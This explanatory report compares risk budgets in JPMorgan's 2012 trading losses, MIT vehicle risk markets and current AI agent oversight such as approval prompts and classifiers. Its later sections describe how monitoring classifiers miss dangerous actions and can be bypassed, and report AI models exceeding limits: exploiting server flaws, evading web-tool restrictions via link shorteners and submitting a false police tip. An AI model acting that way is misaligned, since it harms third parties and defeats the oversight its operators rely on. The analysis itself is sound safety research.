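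The bank calculates value-at-risk for all of a desk's positions together, so a trade that offsets an existing bet can lower the total. This avoids the problem of adding up separate values-at-risk. However, how much a new trade counts against the limit then depends on a model of how it will move with the desk's other positions, and few people outside the desk may understand that model.

### From breach to loss

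The Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, about $350 billion. Its synthetic credit portfolio traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. According to the Senate report, the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 in net notional value, the amount of debt its contracts covered after subtracting those that cancelled out.

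In December 2011 JPMorgan told its Chief Investment Office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital regulators require. The usual way is to sell risky positions. The traders had mostly bet that companies' credit would worsen, and they instead bought opposite bets to offset these. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled to $157 billion and had become a bet that credit would improve.

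| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 16 | The office exceeds its value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushes the whole bank over its limit of $125 million |
| January 23 | Dimon approves a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank; the office's own limit rises to $105 million |
| January 27–30 | The bank adopts the new model, and the office's value-at-risk falls from $132 million to $66 million |
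| March 23 | Ina Drew, head of the office, orders the traders to stop trading |
| April 13 | The bank reports that the office's value-at-risk averaged $67 million in the first quarter |
| May 10 | The bank discloses a loss of about $2 billion, returns to the old model and corrects the average to $129 million |
| July 13 | The bank puts the loss so far at $5.8 billion |

The bank later put its first-quarter loss at about $1.4 billion, so more than three quarters of the total loss came after Drew's order. Stopping an AI agent or an employee who has run out of budget prevents the next risky action, but a trader who is told to stop still holds the existing positions. The bank's positions were too large to sell quickly without pushing the price further against it.

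### Doubling a limit without raising it

Under the old model, the office had a value-at-risk of $132 million against a limit of $95 million, and would have had to cut its risk by 28%. Under the new model, it was $29 million below the limit and could increase its risk by 44%. The change in effect raised the limit from $95 million to about $190 million, as measured by the old model.

The bank also raised the limit openly that month, but only by $10 million, for about a week and with senior managers' approval. The new model loosened the limit by nearly ten times as much, and nobody had to approve a higher number or renew it when it expired. Risk budgets in general face this danger, because halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget but looks like a technical correction.

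Senior managers knew that the correction would end the breach. An email about the breach, which reached Dimon, said that the office had an improved model awaiting approval and predicted that the model would cut the office's value-at-risk by 44%, to $57 million. The bank appears to have treated this large predicted fall as the solution to the breach rather than as a reason to check the model more carefully.

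### Who chose the model

According to the Task Force, the project began in 2011 with a trader who thought the existing model was too conservative. The office gave the work to a mathematician in London who had never built a value-at-risk model and had little help. The office also considered a model from JPMorgan's investment bank, which traded similar products, but rejected it as unsuitable.

The traders had a stake in the new model's results, and their side of the business was responsible for building it. If the bank approved the model, they could keep positions they would otherwise have to sell at a loss, and add more. Such a stake can bias a model even if everyone acts honestly, because people constrained by a limit will look hard for reasons it is too strict and have no reason to check whether it is too loose.

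To guard against this, the bank required a separate Model Review Group to approve any new model. But the Task Force found some evidence of pressure on the group to finish quickly. The reviewers did only limited back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's past predictions with actual gains and losses. They also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they assumed a more sophisticated model would be more accurate.

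The traders' complaint may have had some merit. A model can overstate risk, and a bank that could never correct one would have to turn down worthwhile trades. New international capital rules also gave the bank an independent reason to update its models, and partly explain the timing. The bank could have reduced the conflict of interest by running both models side by side for several months and keeping the old limit in force until the trial ended. Or it could have cut the limit from $95 million to about $48 million when it changed the model, so that the new measure permitted the same positions as the old one. Managers who wanted to allow more risk could then have decided to do so openly.

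### The spreadsheet error

The new model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. In May the bank discovered a mistake in a formula that measured how much a rate had changed. The formula divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, for example, the correct calculation divides the change by the average of the two rates: 0.10 / 1.05, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum: 0.10 / 2.10, or 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change that went through the formula and made the market look half as volatile.

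An error of this size could explain the whole fall in value-at-risk if it affected every position. But the Task Force couldn't determine when the error entered the calculation, so it is unclear how much of the January fall it caused.

The error was an accident, but it probably lasted longer because the traders benefited from it. If it had doubled the office's value-at-risk instead, they would have had a strong reason to find it within days. A bank could fix the formula and still have the underlying problem, because a model can understate risk even when its arithmetic is correct.

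### Alarms that the bank ignored

The office had several limits besides value-at-risk, and the bank did not change how it measured risk against those in January. Many of them served as warnings. According to the Senate report, the office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, compared with six times in the third quarter of 2011.

One limit capped how much the office could gain or lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office exceeded it in January and was more than 1,000% over by April. Its staff said the measure was outdated and misleading, and kept trading. The bank did not change this measure, but it failed to enforce the limit.

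Another measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in an extremely bad case. In early March the estimate was $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual loss. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, dismissed the figure as "garbage". The match is partly luck, since the calculation was not a forecast, but the scale of the danger was right.

The warnings about accumulated losses had a different weakness. They depended on the traders' own estimates of what their positions were worth. The Senate report found that the traders began choosing more favourable prices from the range available in the market, and that this hid $432 million of losses by mid-March. US prosecutors charged two employees over the valuations in 2013 but dropped the case in 2017.

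JPMorgan Chase conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" had been poor in the first quarter. Escalation here means passing warnings to senior managers.

These ignored breaches make it harder to say how much the new value-at-risk model mattered. Managers who tolerated a breach of 1,000% on one limit might also have tolerated a breach of 40% on another, or extended the temporary increase. But the value-at-risk breach was the one that reached the chief executive, because it put the whole bank over its limit. Under the old model, the office's value-at-risk averaged $129 million for the quarter, so the breach would probably have continued for weeks and senior managers would have had to keep dealing with it.

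Even the old model greatly understated the danger. On April 10 the portfolio lost about $400 million, which was six times the average value-at-risk under the new model and three times the average under the old one. Both models relied on past price movements, so they could not show what would happen once other traders knew that JPMorgan held an enormous position and might have to sell. A cap on the portfolio's size would have helped, but the Task Force found that the bank had set limits only for the office as a whole, not for the synthetic credit portfolio.

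### Would approving each trade have worked better?

The portfolio grew by $106 billion in the first quarter, or about $1.7 billion per trading day. An official who approved trades one at a time could have taken each purchase for a hedge, a trade that reduces risk, because each offset part of an existing bet. The danger came from the portfolio's total size, which had grown too large for the market, and the official would have needed a running total to see it.

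The numerical limits provided totals and gave warnings from January onwards, months before the public knew of any loss. A review of the whole trading strategy might also have worked, if someone independent had asked in January why a plan to reduce risk required the portfolio to triple. But that review would have been a single decision about a total, which is quite different from checking trades.

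### What regulators changed

Some of the necessary rules already existed. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told banks to have their models challenged by competent people independent of those who built or used them. According to the Senate report, the Comptroller's office received the bank's reports of the January breach and the expected fall in value-at-risk but did not look into them at the time. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later urged the central bank to improve its own supervision, as beSpacific's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* summarises.

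On January 14, 2013, JPMorgan Chase accepted consent orders from both regulators, binding itself to fix problems. It reported that many of the required changes matched what its own inquiries had recommended. In September it agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to US and British authorities.

In 2014 the Comptroller's office issued standards for large banks that address ignored limit breaches. A bank must rank breaches by severity, record how it resolves them and hold particular people accountable. The Volcker rule, which US regulators completed in December 2013, restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Under the rule, banks must show that a hedge reduces specific, identifiable risks, and those with large trading operations must also report each desk's limits and how much of them it uses.

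The Basel Committee's market risk standards, agreed in 2016 and revised in 2019, deal most directly with measurement. They replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall and allow more time for selling some positions. The old rules allowed ten days for every position, while the new ones allow 40 days for the debt of financially strong companies. If risk grows with the square root of time, this doubles the measured risk (√(40/10) = 2).

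The standards also let a desk use its own model only if it passes two tests. The desk's daily losses must not exceed the model's 99% value-at-risk more than 12 times in a year, and the model's daily profits and losses must be close to the actual ones. If the desk fails either test, the bank has to use a standard formula written by regulators, which usually requires more capital, so a lenient model can cost the bank money.

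This test may still be too slow to catch a case like JPMorgan's. If a model reports half the true value-at-risk and daily results follow a bell curve, losses would exceed the model's 99% limit on about 12% of days instead of 1%. The bank used its faulty model for about 73 trading days, so only about nine such losses would be expected in that time. Testing the model on earlier data before approving it would have been faster.

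The standards determine how much capital a bank must hold, but the bank still sets its own trading limits. Governments have also been slow to apply them. The European Union, for example, postponed its start date from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027.

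## Sharing out collision risk among vehicles by a market price

Unlike JPMorgan's traders, vehicles that share a risk budget have no stake in the model that measures their risk, because their operator writes both the software that estimates each vehicle's risk and the software that works out how much risk it should take. From 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams of MIT developed ways to divide a fixed probability of failure within a vehicle's route and then among several vehicles, using a simulated market. Under their assumptions, trade provably leads to the optimal division of the risk, which a market among employees can only approximate.

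### Where a race car should take its risks

Ono and Williams illustrate the idea with a race car driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of crashing. The driver should keep to the middle of the track on the straight and pass close to the wall at the corner, because the same risk saves more time there.

To plan such a route, a computer has to convert the allowed risk into a distance. Suppose a drone's altitude error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre. To keep the chance of hitting the ground to 0.1%, the drone must aim 3.09 metres above it. Allowing 0.2% reduces the height to 2.88 metres, and allowing 0.3% reduces it to 2.75. Each extra tenth of a percent lowers the height by less than the one before.

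Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), divide a vehicle's total risk along its route as follows:

1. Give every obstacle at every time step an equal share of the allowed risk.
2. Find the cheapest route that respects the resulting safety margins.
3. Where the route stays well clear of a margin, take back part of the unused risk.
4. Divide this among the places where the route runs right along a margin.
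5. Repeat until the cost stops falling.

The cost never rises from one round to the next, because the method takes back only risk that the current route doesn't use.

The method was tested on 237 random problems, in which a simulated vehicle had to stay between two walls for ten time steps with at most a 5% chance of failure. It took a third of a second on average, and its routes had a 3.8% chance of failure. An older, very cautious method produced routes with less than a 0.001% chance of failure, but they needed almost four times as much control effort. A method based on random sampling needed nearly the same control effort as the tested method but took 212 seconds. The published averages don't include a plain equal split of the risk, so they don't show how much the reallocation itself contributed.

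### From a shared cap to a price

Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, extended the idea to missions that fail if any one vehicle fails. The operator sets a cap, S:

P(at least one vehicle fails) ≤ S

By the union bound, the vehicles stay within this cap if each vehicle i has at most a probability dᵢ of failing, and

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ S

Let Jᵢ(dᵢ) be the least time, fuel or other resource that vehicle i needs to do its job with a failure probability of dᵢ. The operator wants the risk shares dᵢ that minimize the sum of Jᵢ(dᵢ) over all vehicles.

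At the best division, a little more risk would save every vehicle the same amount. If it would save one vehicle more than another, the operator could lower the total cost by moving some risk between them. Call this common saving p, the price of risk. Each vehicle's computer can then find the right share on its own by minimising

Jᵢ(dᵢ) + p × dᵢ

This sum is lowest where the cost falls at exactly the rate p as the allowed risk rises, or −Jᵢ′(dᵢ) = p.

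A central computer finds the price by trial and error. It announces a price, and each vehicle's computer returns the amount of risk that minimises its own sum. The central computer then raises the price if the amounts add up to more than S and lowers it if they add up to less. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for "groping". If the total is below S even at a price of zero, every vehicle can have all the risk it can use.

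### Two vehicles and a cap of 3%

Suppose two vehicles have costs of 1/d₁ and 4/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their shares of a joint collision risk capped at 0.03. If risk has a price p, the first vehicle minimises 1/d₁ + p × d₁, which gives d₁ = 1/√p. The second minimises 4/d₂ + p × d₂, which gives d₂ = 2/√p. Their total demand is 3/√p.

| Price | First vehicle | Second vehicle | Total demand | Next step |
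|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2% | 4% | 6% | Raise the price |
| 40,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | Lower the price |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 3% | Stop |

At a price of 10,000, the vehicles' costs are 1/0.01 = 100 and 4/0.02 = 200, a total of 300. With an equal split of 1.5% each, the total would be about 333.

The vehicles reach the same result if they start with equal shares and trade. The first sells half a percentage point of risk to the second for 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. Its cost rises by 33, so it gains 17. The second vehicle's cost falls by 67 and it pays 50, so it also gains 17. In the MIT method no money changes hands, and the payment is only a term in each vehicle's calculation.

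The price also shows how much loosening a strict cap would save, as in IBM's market. With the cap near 3%, raising it by 0.1 percentage points would save about 10 units.

### Fighting a simulated fire

A longer account, *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (2009), applies the method to two simulated aircraft fighting a forest fire, a water tanker and a reconnaissance plane. Both do their jobs better at low altitude but risk hitting the ground. The cap on their combined risk was 0.1%, and the penalty for altitude above the fire was 100 times as large for the tanker as for the reconnaissance plane.

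The market gave the tanker 99.2% of the risk and the other plane 0.8%. The tanker took almost all of its share directly above the fire, then climbed as fast as it could. The combined objective value was within 0.01% of what a single computer planning for both aircraft achieved. The split was so unequal because of the factor of 100, which Ono and Williams chose.

Since a central planner finds practically the same answer, the market's advantage here is speed. Ono and Williams timed three methods on random terrain, averaging ten runs for each number of vehicles:

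| Vehicles | One central planner | Market with simple price steps | Market with Brent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 s | 80.6 s | 6.4 s |
| 4 | 63.8 s | 540.5 s | 18.1 s |
| 8 | 318.5 s | 797.8 s | 37.5 s |

The simple method changes the price in proportion to the excess demand. Brent's method, a standard technique for solving equations, uses earlier results to make better guesses. Even with communication delays left out of the times, the market slows down as vehicles join, because every round must wait for the slowest computer.

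In a 2012 doctoral thesis, republished as *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk* (2018), Ono built the market into a more general mission planner and tested the planner in simulation too.

### When no price works

The method requires costs to fall smoothly as the allowed risk rises, with each extra unit of risk reducing them by less than the last. Ono and Williams prove that costs do so for vehicles with linear motion, bell-curve errors and suitably simple goals. They also assume that the vehicles don't interfere with each other, so the collisions are with the ground or a wall.

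A choice between two routes breaks the first condition. Suppose each of two vehicles can take a shortcut that saves 100 units of cost and adds a 2% chance of failure, and the joint cap is 3%. Both take the shortcut at any price below 5,000, which brings the total risk to 4%, and neither takes it at any price above 5,000. The best plan sends one vehicle through the shortcut, but this is possible only at a price of exactly 5,000, where both vehicles are indifferent and something other than the price has to decide which one takes it.

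Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, adapted the market to choices of this kind. In their simulations, teams of five or ten robots use camera images to pick routes through a network of waypoints, and must avoid obstacles and each other. Each robot minimises the length of its route plus the price times its risk. If a robot has no route within its share of the risk, the planner divides the risk again.

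In the hardest problems with ten robots, fixed equal shares never succeeded, because some robot always needed more than its share. The market succeeded in nearly all cases once the budget was slightly above the minimum the team needed. A simpler method, which moves spare risk to robots that are short of it, succeeded almost as often except at the tightest budgets, where its success rate fell to about 75%. When the budget was looser, it found longer routes than the market did. Most of the gain in success therefore came from moving risk between robots, and the price mainly helped to allocate it well.

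Parimi and Williams give up the earlier guarantees. Their planner may miss the best division of risk, or find none when one exists. They also measure risk by a score for closeness to obstacles, so a cap on the total doesn't translate into a probability of collision. A neural network predicts the score, and the cap limits only the prediction. They flew small drones along the planned routes without collisions, which showed that the plans could be carried out but didn't measure failure rates.

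Other recent work addresses weaknesses in the original mathematics. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) note that methods may never converge if they alternate between dividing the risk and choosing how a vehicle corrects its errors. They instead make both choices at once, selecting the correction rule from a prepared list.

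*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) estimates the risk of a drone's whole path as one event. It avoids the union bound, which adds up the risks at each moment and so overstates the total when a single gust keeps the drone off course for several moments. Estimating the risk as one event wastes less of the allowance, but it gives a single figure, with no separate shares to trade.

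Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, found a flaw in what planners usually minimise. A drone that crashes early uses little battery, so a planner that minimises average battery use may use its failure allowance on crashes to lower that average. Their remedy is to minimise battery use on safe flights only.

### Which conditions hold for AI agents

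The price search itself is easy to apply in other settings. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses almost the same procedure to divide a fixed amount of computing among questions put to a language model. But nobody can count risk as exactly as a computer can count the computing each answer used. According to Mohammadi, AI agents' actions are hard to price because they vary widely, whoever requests an action may misdescribe it, and the agents' failures are correlated.

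The most serious gap is the lack of a physical model for AI agents. A drone's failure probability follows from its altitude and the size of its errors, which engineers can measure in advance, but no comparable formula exists for the chance that an AI agent will delete the wrong database.

Past averages can also mislead. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) considers AI agents that create other AI agents to work on parts of a task. Suppose half of the proposed actions are harmless and half have a 2% chance of causing harm, so a charge of 1% per action is right on average. If the parent agent passes on only the difficult cases, every action that goes ahead has a 2% risk. A budget of 5% then allows five actions with a combined risk of nearly 10%. Wang proves that the union bound still keeps the total risk within the budget if each charge accounts for everything known at the time, including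 why the action was selected, but the proof doesn't show how to obtain such charges.

Safety depends more on accurate risk estimates than on honest demand. In the two-vehicle example, suppose the first vehicle's software exaggerates its cost as 16/d₁. The price rises to 40,000, the first vehicle gets 2% and the second gets 1%. The true total cost is then 450, which is worse than an equal split, but the total risk is still 3%. If the second vehicle's software instead understates its risk by a factor of five, the total risk recorded in the market is 3%, but the true total could be as high as 11%.

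An organisation that runs all its own AI agents could have the runtime calculate their demand, as the MIT vehicles' software does. That calculation would still need an estimate of what each action is worth, which often only the agent can provide. The agent may overrate its task, or a malicious web page may persuade it that the task is urgent.

If the machines belong to competing owners, payments can encourage honest bidding. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, auction "avoidance credits" to robots that are about to come too close to each other. A robot with more credits has to change course less. Each robot pays for the loss its presence causes the others, a rule designed to make truthful bidding the best strategy. The bids affect only how much each robot changes course, while a separate control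 rule keeps the robots apart, so a false bid can't cause a collision. AI agents bidding for permission to take risks would lack that protection unless someone else set the charges.

*From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (Vassiliades, 2026) proposes a clearinghouse that assigns tasks to people, robots and language-model assistants based on their own predictions of success and risk. It compares the predictions with the results and requires larger safety margins from overconfident participants. The paper reports no experiments. The comparison should work for a drone's prediction that it has an 82% chance of finishing within six minutes, because a few dozen flights would reveal a large error. Disproving an AI agent's prediction that it has a 0.1% chance of leaking data might take thousands of tasks.

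The condition that all failures count alike is easier to replace. Losing either firefighting aircraft ends the mission, so capping the probability of failure is enough. An AI agent's failures can differ greatly in harm, from sending an embarrassing email to wiring $1 million to a thief. An operator could cap expected loss instead, and the price calculation would work the same way, but someone would have to put a value on each kind of harm.

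The MIT vehicles also settle their shares before they set off, whereas AI agents discover what they need to do as they work, so the right price isn't known at the start. A controller could adjust the price along the way. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) tests this on a simulated robot that can save time by crossing a busy zone. As the permitted contact rate fell from 30% to 2%, the actual rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1% and the path cost rose by about half. The robot met the limit only on average, and individual runs could exceed it at intermediate budgets.

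Wang reaches a similar result for AI agents. A price can show which agents should receive permission to act, but it limits only the average charge over many tasks. Wang adds a running total to keep each task within its budget.

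## Approval prompts and spending limits in today's AI agents

Most AI agents in everyday use must get approval for each action. Many operators also cap what an agent may spend on computing. Neither practice tracks the total risk the agent has taken.

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's tests of its own commercial product, Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Independent studies are fewer and narrower.

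### How an agent asks permission

In manual mode, Claude Code shows each command it proposes to run and waits for the user to approve or reject it. Users can also write rules that approve commands in advance. These rules can be as narrow as allowing a program that formats code, or as broad as allowing any Python script. The broad rule permits almost anything, since a script can delete files or send them to a stranger.

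Broad permission rules, which work like a clearance, are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) by June 2026. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

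Users who dislike prompts can instead confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that each new tool then needs configuring and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits before starting work. This suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

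In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, so human review would have added less than one percentage point. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

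These testers had no code of their own at stake, so a developer protecting a real database might look harder. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

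People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic cautions that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing the setting to suit their preferences.

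Experienced users seem to be replacing approval with supervision. This can work when an agent spends half an hour on the wrong approach, but a deletion that takes a second is finished before the user can interrupt it.

### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. It sorts actions into three groups:

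1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, as do those that the user's narrower rules allow. Auto mode suspends very broad rules.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length about any action it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages so that persuasive text from the agent, or a malicious instruction planted on a web page, can't cause the classifier to approve an action.

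After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must go back to approving actions manually. This running total counts only refusals, so an agent whose dangerous actions all pass the classifier never gets closer to the limit.

Anthropic's two publications report these error rates for the full classifier:

| Actions tested | Number | Error |
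|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what a user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an agent that oversteps while trying to help, but it is also the least precise. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The quick first judgement alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. At that rate, it would needlessly refuse 850 of every 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 40 for the full classifier.

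In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

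Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the second test, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known cases.

*Ajar* (2026), an independent study, measured how much unnecessary access various agent defences leave open. The researchers tested auto mode by using the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) to make the agent propose particular actions. When they moved the same instructions to the user's message, auto mode allowed every action. This fits a design that treats the user's request as consent, but it means the check offers little protection when a user asks for something unwise.

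How often filters wrongly block legitimate actions depends heavily on their settings. *Parallax* (2026) tested a different set of filters on 50 legitimate actions. The default settings blocked none of them and the strictest blocked 18. A classifier trained to spot malicious text caused 14 of those 18 blocks. It misclassified ordinary actions, such as sending an email, with a confidence of 1.00. A risk budget that used this confidence as the probability of harm would have assigned the maximum risk to routine work.

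Even an accurate classifier lowers the rate of harm without limiting the total. If one in every 1,000 proposed actions is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, then in 10,000 proposed actions an average of 1.7 dangerous ones go ahead, and the chance of at least one is about 82%. If a better classifier halves the miss rate but users respond by running their agents for twice as long, the expected number of dangerous actions that go ahead stays the same.

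### What approval does better than a budget

An approval decision can be based on facts that a price list leaves out. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete the branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. A fixed charge for deleting a branch would be the same in both cases.

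Sending code to a server can be routine if the server is private but a leak if it is public. A formula could account for the destination when calculating how much of the risk budget the action uses, but only if its author foresaw that the destination mattered.

Automatic approvers are also getting more context. The one in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) judges a command by its observed effects as well as its text. A language model receives a report of these effects, along with the user's task and the earlier steps. It checks, among other things, whether the command touched passwords, weakened a security control or set something up to run later. If the model approves, the system keeps the results. Otherwise, the system gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer alternative.

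Approval also assigns responsibility. If a manager approves a payment to a fraudulent supplier, the organisation knows whom to ask about it. Under a risk budget, somebody accepted a level of average harm, but perhaps nobody chose to make that payment. Approval's advantage shrinks as prompts multiply, because a developer who answers hundreds a day is formally responsible for decisions that nobody could have studied properly.

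Approval is most valuable for actions that carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose an action has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss. Its expected loss is $500, so a daily budget of $1,000 in expected losses would allow two such actions a day. An agent that took both every day would have about a 5% chance of losing $5 million at least once over 250 working days. An approver can refuse the action however much of the budget is left, just as IBM's hard boundary blocked actions regardless of the remaining budget.

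Auto mode has a similar boundary, a list of "hard denies" that includes sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reserving prompts for such cases might also make each review more careful, since the testers became less attentive as prompts accumulated, though the experiment didn't test this.

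### Budgets for tokens, calls and money

AI agents already have budgets that limit cost rather than risk. In *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends three nested limits for each cycle (one round of reasoning and action), each task and each day, respectively.

For example, an operator might allow $0.50 per cycle, $5 per task and $40 per day. An agent whose cycles cost $0.20 each stays within the per-cycle limit but has to stop after 25 cycles on the same task. If every task costs $4.50, the agent can finish eight in a day, and a ninth would exceed the daily limit.

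AWS also recommends capping the number of tool calls and the growth of the agent's memory. As spending nears the daily limit, the system should slow the agent down before stopping it. The checks should run before each action and outside the agent's own control loop, so that nobody can talk the agent into ignoring them.

A risk budget could use nearly all of this machinery, but it would need a different unit. AWS designed its limits to control costs, and the cost of an action has little to do with its potential harm. Summarising 1,000 harmless documents can use millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and operators pay for. Deleting a customer database might take one short command and cost less than a cent.

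Limits on tool calls have a similar problem. A script that sends 5,000 emails can count as one call, while opening 50 files one at a time counts as 50. A strict cap gives the agent a reason to combine many steps into one script, which is harder to review. A strict token limit could also increase risk, because the agent might skip backups and tests to save tokens.

These limits still provide some protection. An agent stuck in a loop has fewer chances to do damage if the system stops it after 25 cycles. A purchase limit is better because it directly caps how much the agent can lose through bad purchases. An agent with a $200 payment card can't lose more than $200 on that card, but the limit wouldn't prevent it from emailing the customer list to a competitor.

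Some research is moving towards a more suitable unit. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model that estimates how likely each of several statements about a proposed action is to be true. A separate step decides whether to allow the action. In the study, explicit policy boundaries improved detection and reduced false alarms. The probabilities don't measure severity, so a budget would also need an estimate of the damage, as IBM's formula did.

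### Matching the check to the risk

Per-action approval can check some actions more closely than others. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a common way for systems to decide how much checking an action needs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the engineers who write internet standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless it is updated.

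Under the proposal, a system estimates the risk of an action before the agent takes it and chooses one of several levels of oversight. At the lowest level, the agent acts alone. At the next, it prepares the action and a person confirms it. At the highest, the system blocks the action until a person authorises it. The system then records the estimated risk, the estimation method, the required level of oversight and whether that level was met.

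Zagarella adds a rule for adjusting the levels over time. If an agent's work fails a check, the system immediately requires one more level of oversight for that kind of action. It relaxes the requirement only after a sustained run of passes. Zagarella reasons that missing a dangerous action usually does far more harm than supervising an agent too closely for a while.

The draft gives two inconsistent rules for when to increase oversight. One requires more oversight after a single failure, while the other requires it only when the pass rate falls below a lower threshold. If that threshold is 90%, one failure in 100 checks would increase oversight under the first rule but not the second.

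Grading could reduce approval fatigue by sending people fewer prompts. But, like RAdAC, it has no running total. The adjustment rule doesn't fill the gap, because it responds to failures that have already happened. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, there is a 90% chance that 100 in a row will pass, and the system may then relax its checks although the risk is unchanged. (Separate checks on many AI agents leave a larger gap, since each agent can pass while their combined risk grows.)

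The draft also doesn't specify how to calculate the risk, and Zagarella warns that the required oversight is only as trustworthy as that estimate. The draft recommends monitoring for unusual drops in the required level of oversight, and JPMorgan's experience suggests that someone independent should do this.

### Forms that no rule covered

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups these actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

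In the best-known case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model used it to submit a tip falsely suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. The police system flagged the message as spam, and nobody investigated it.

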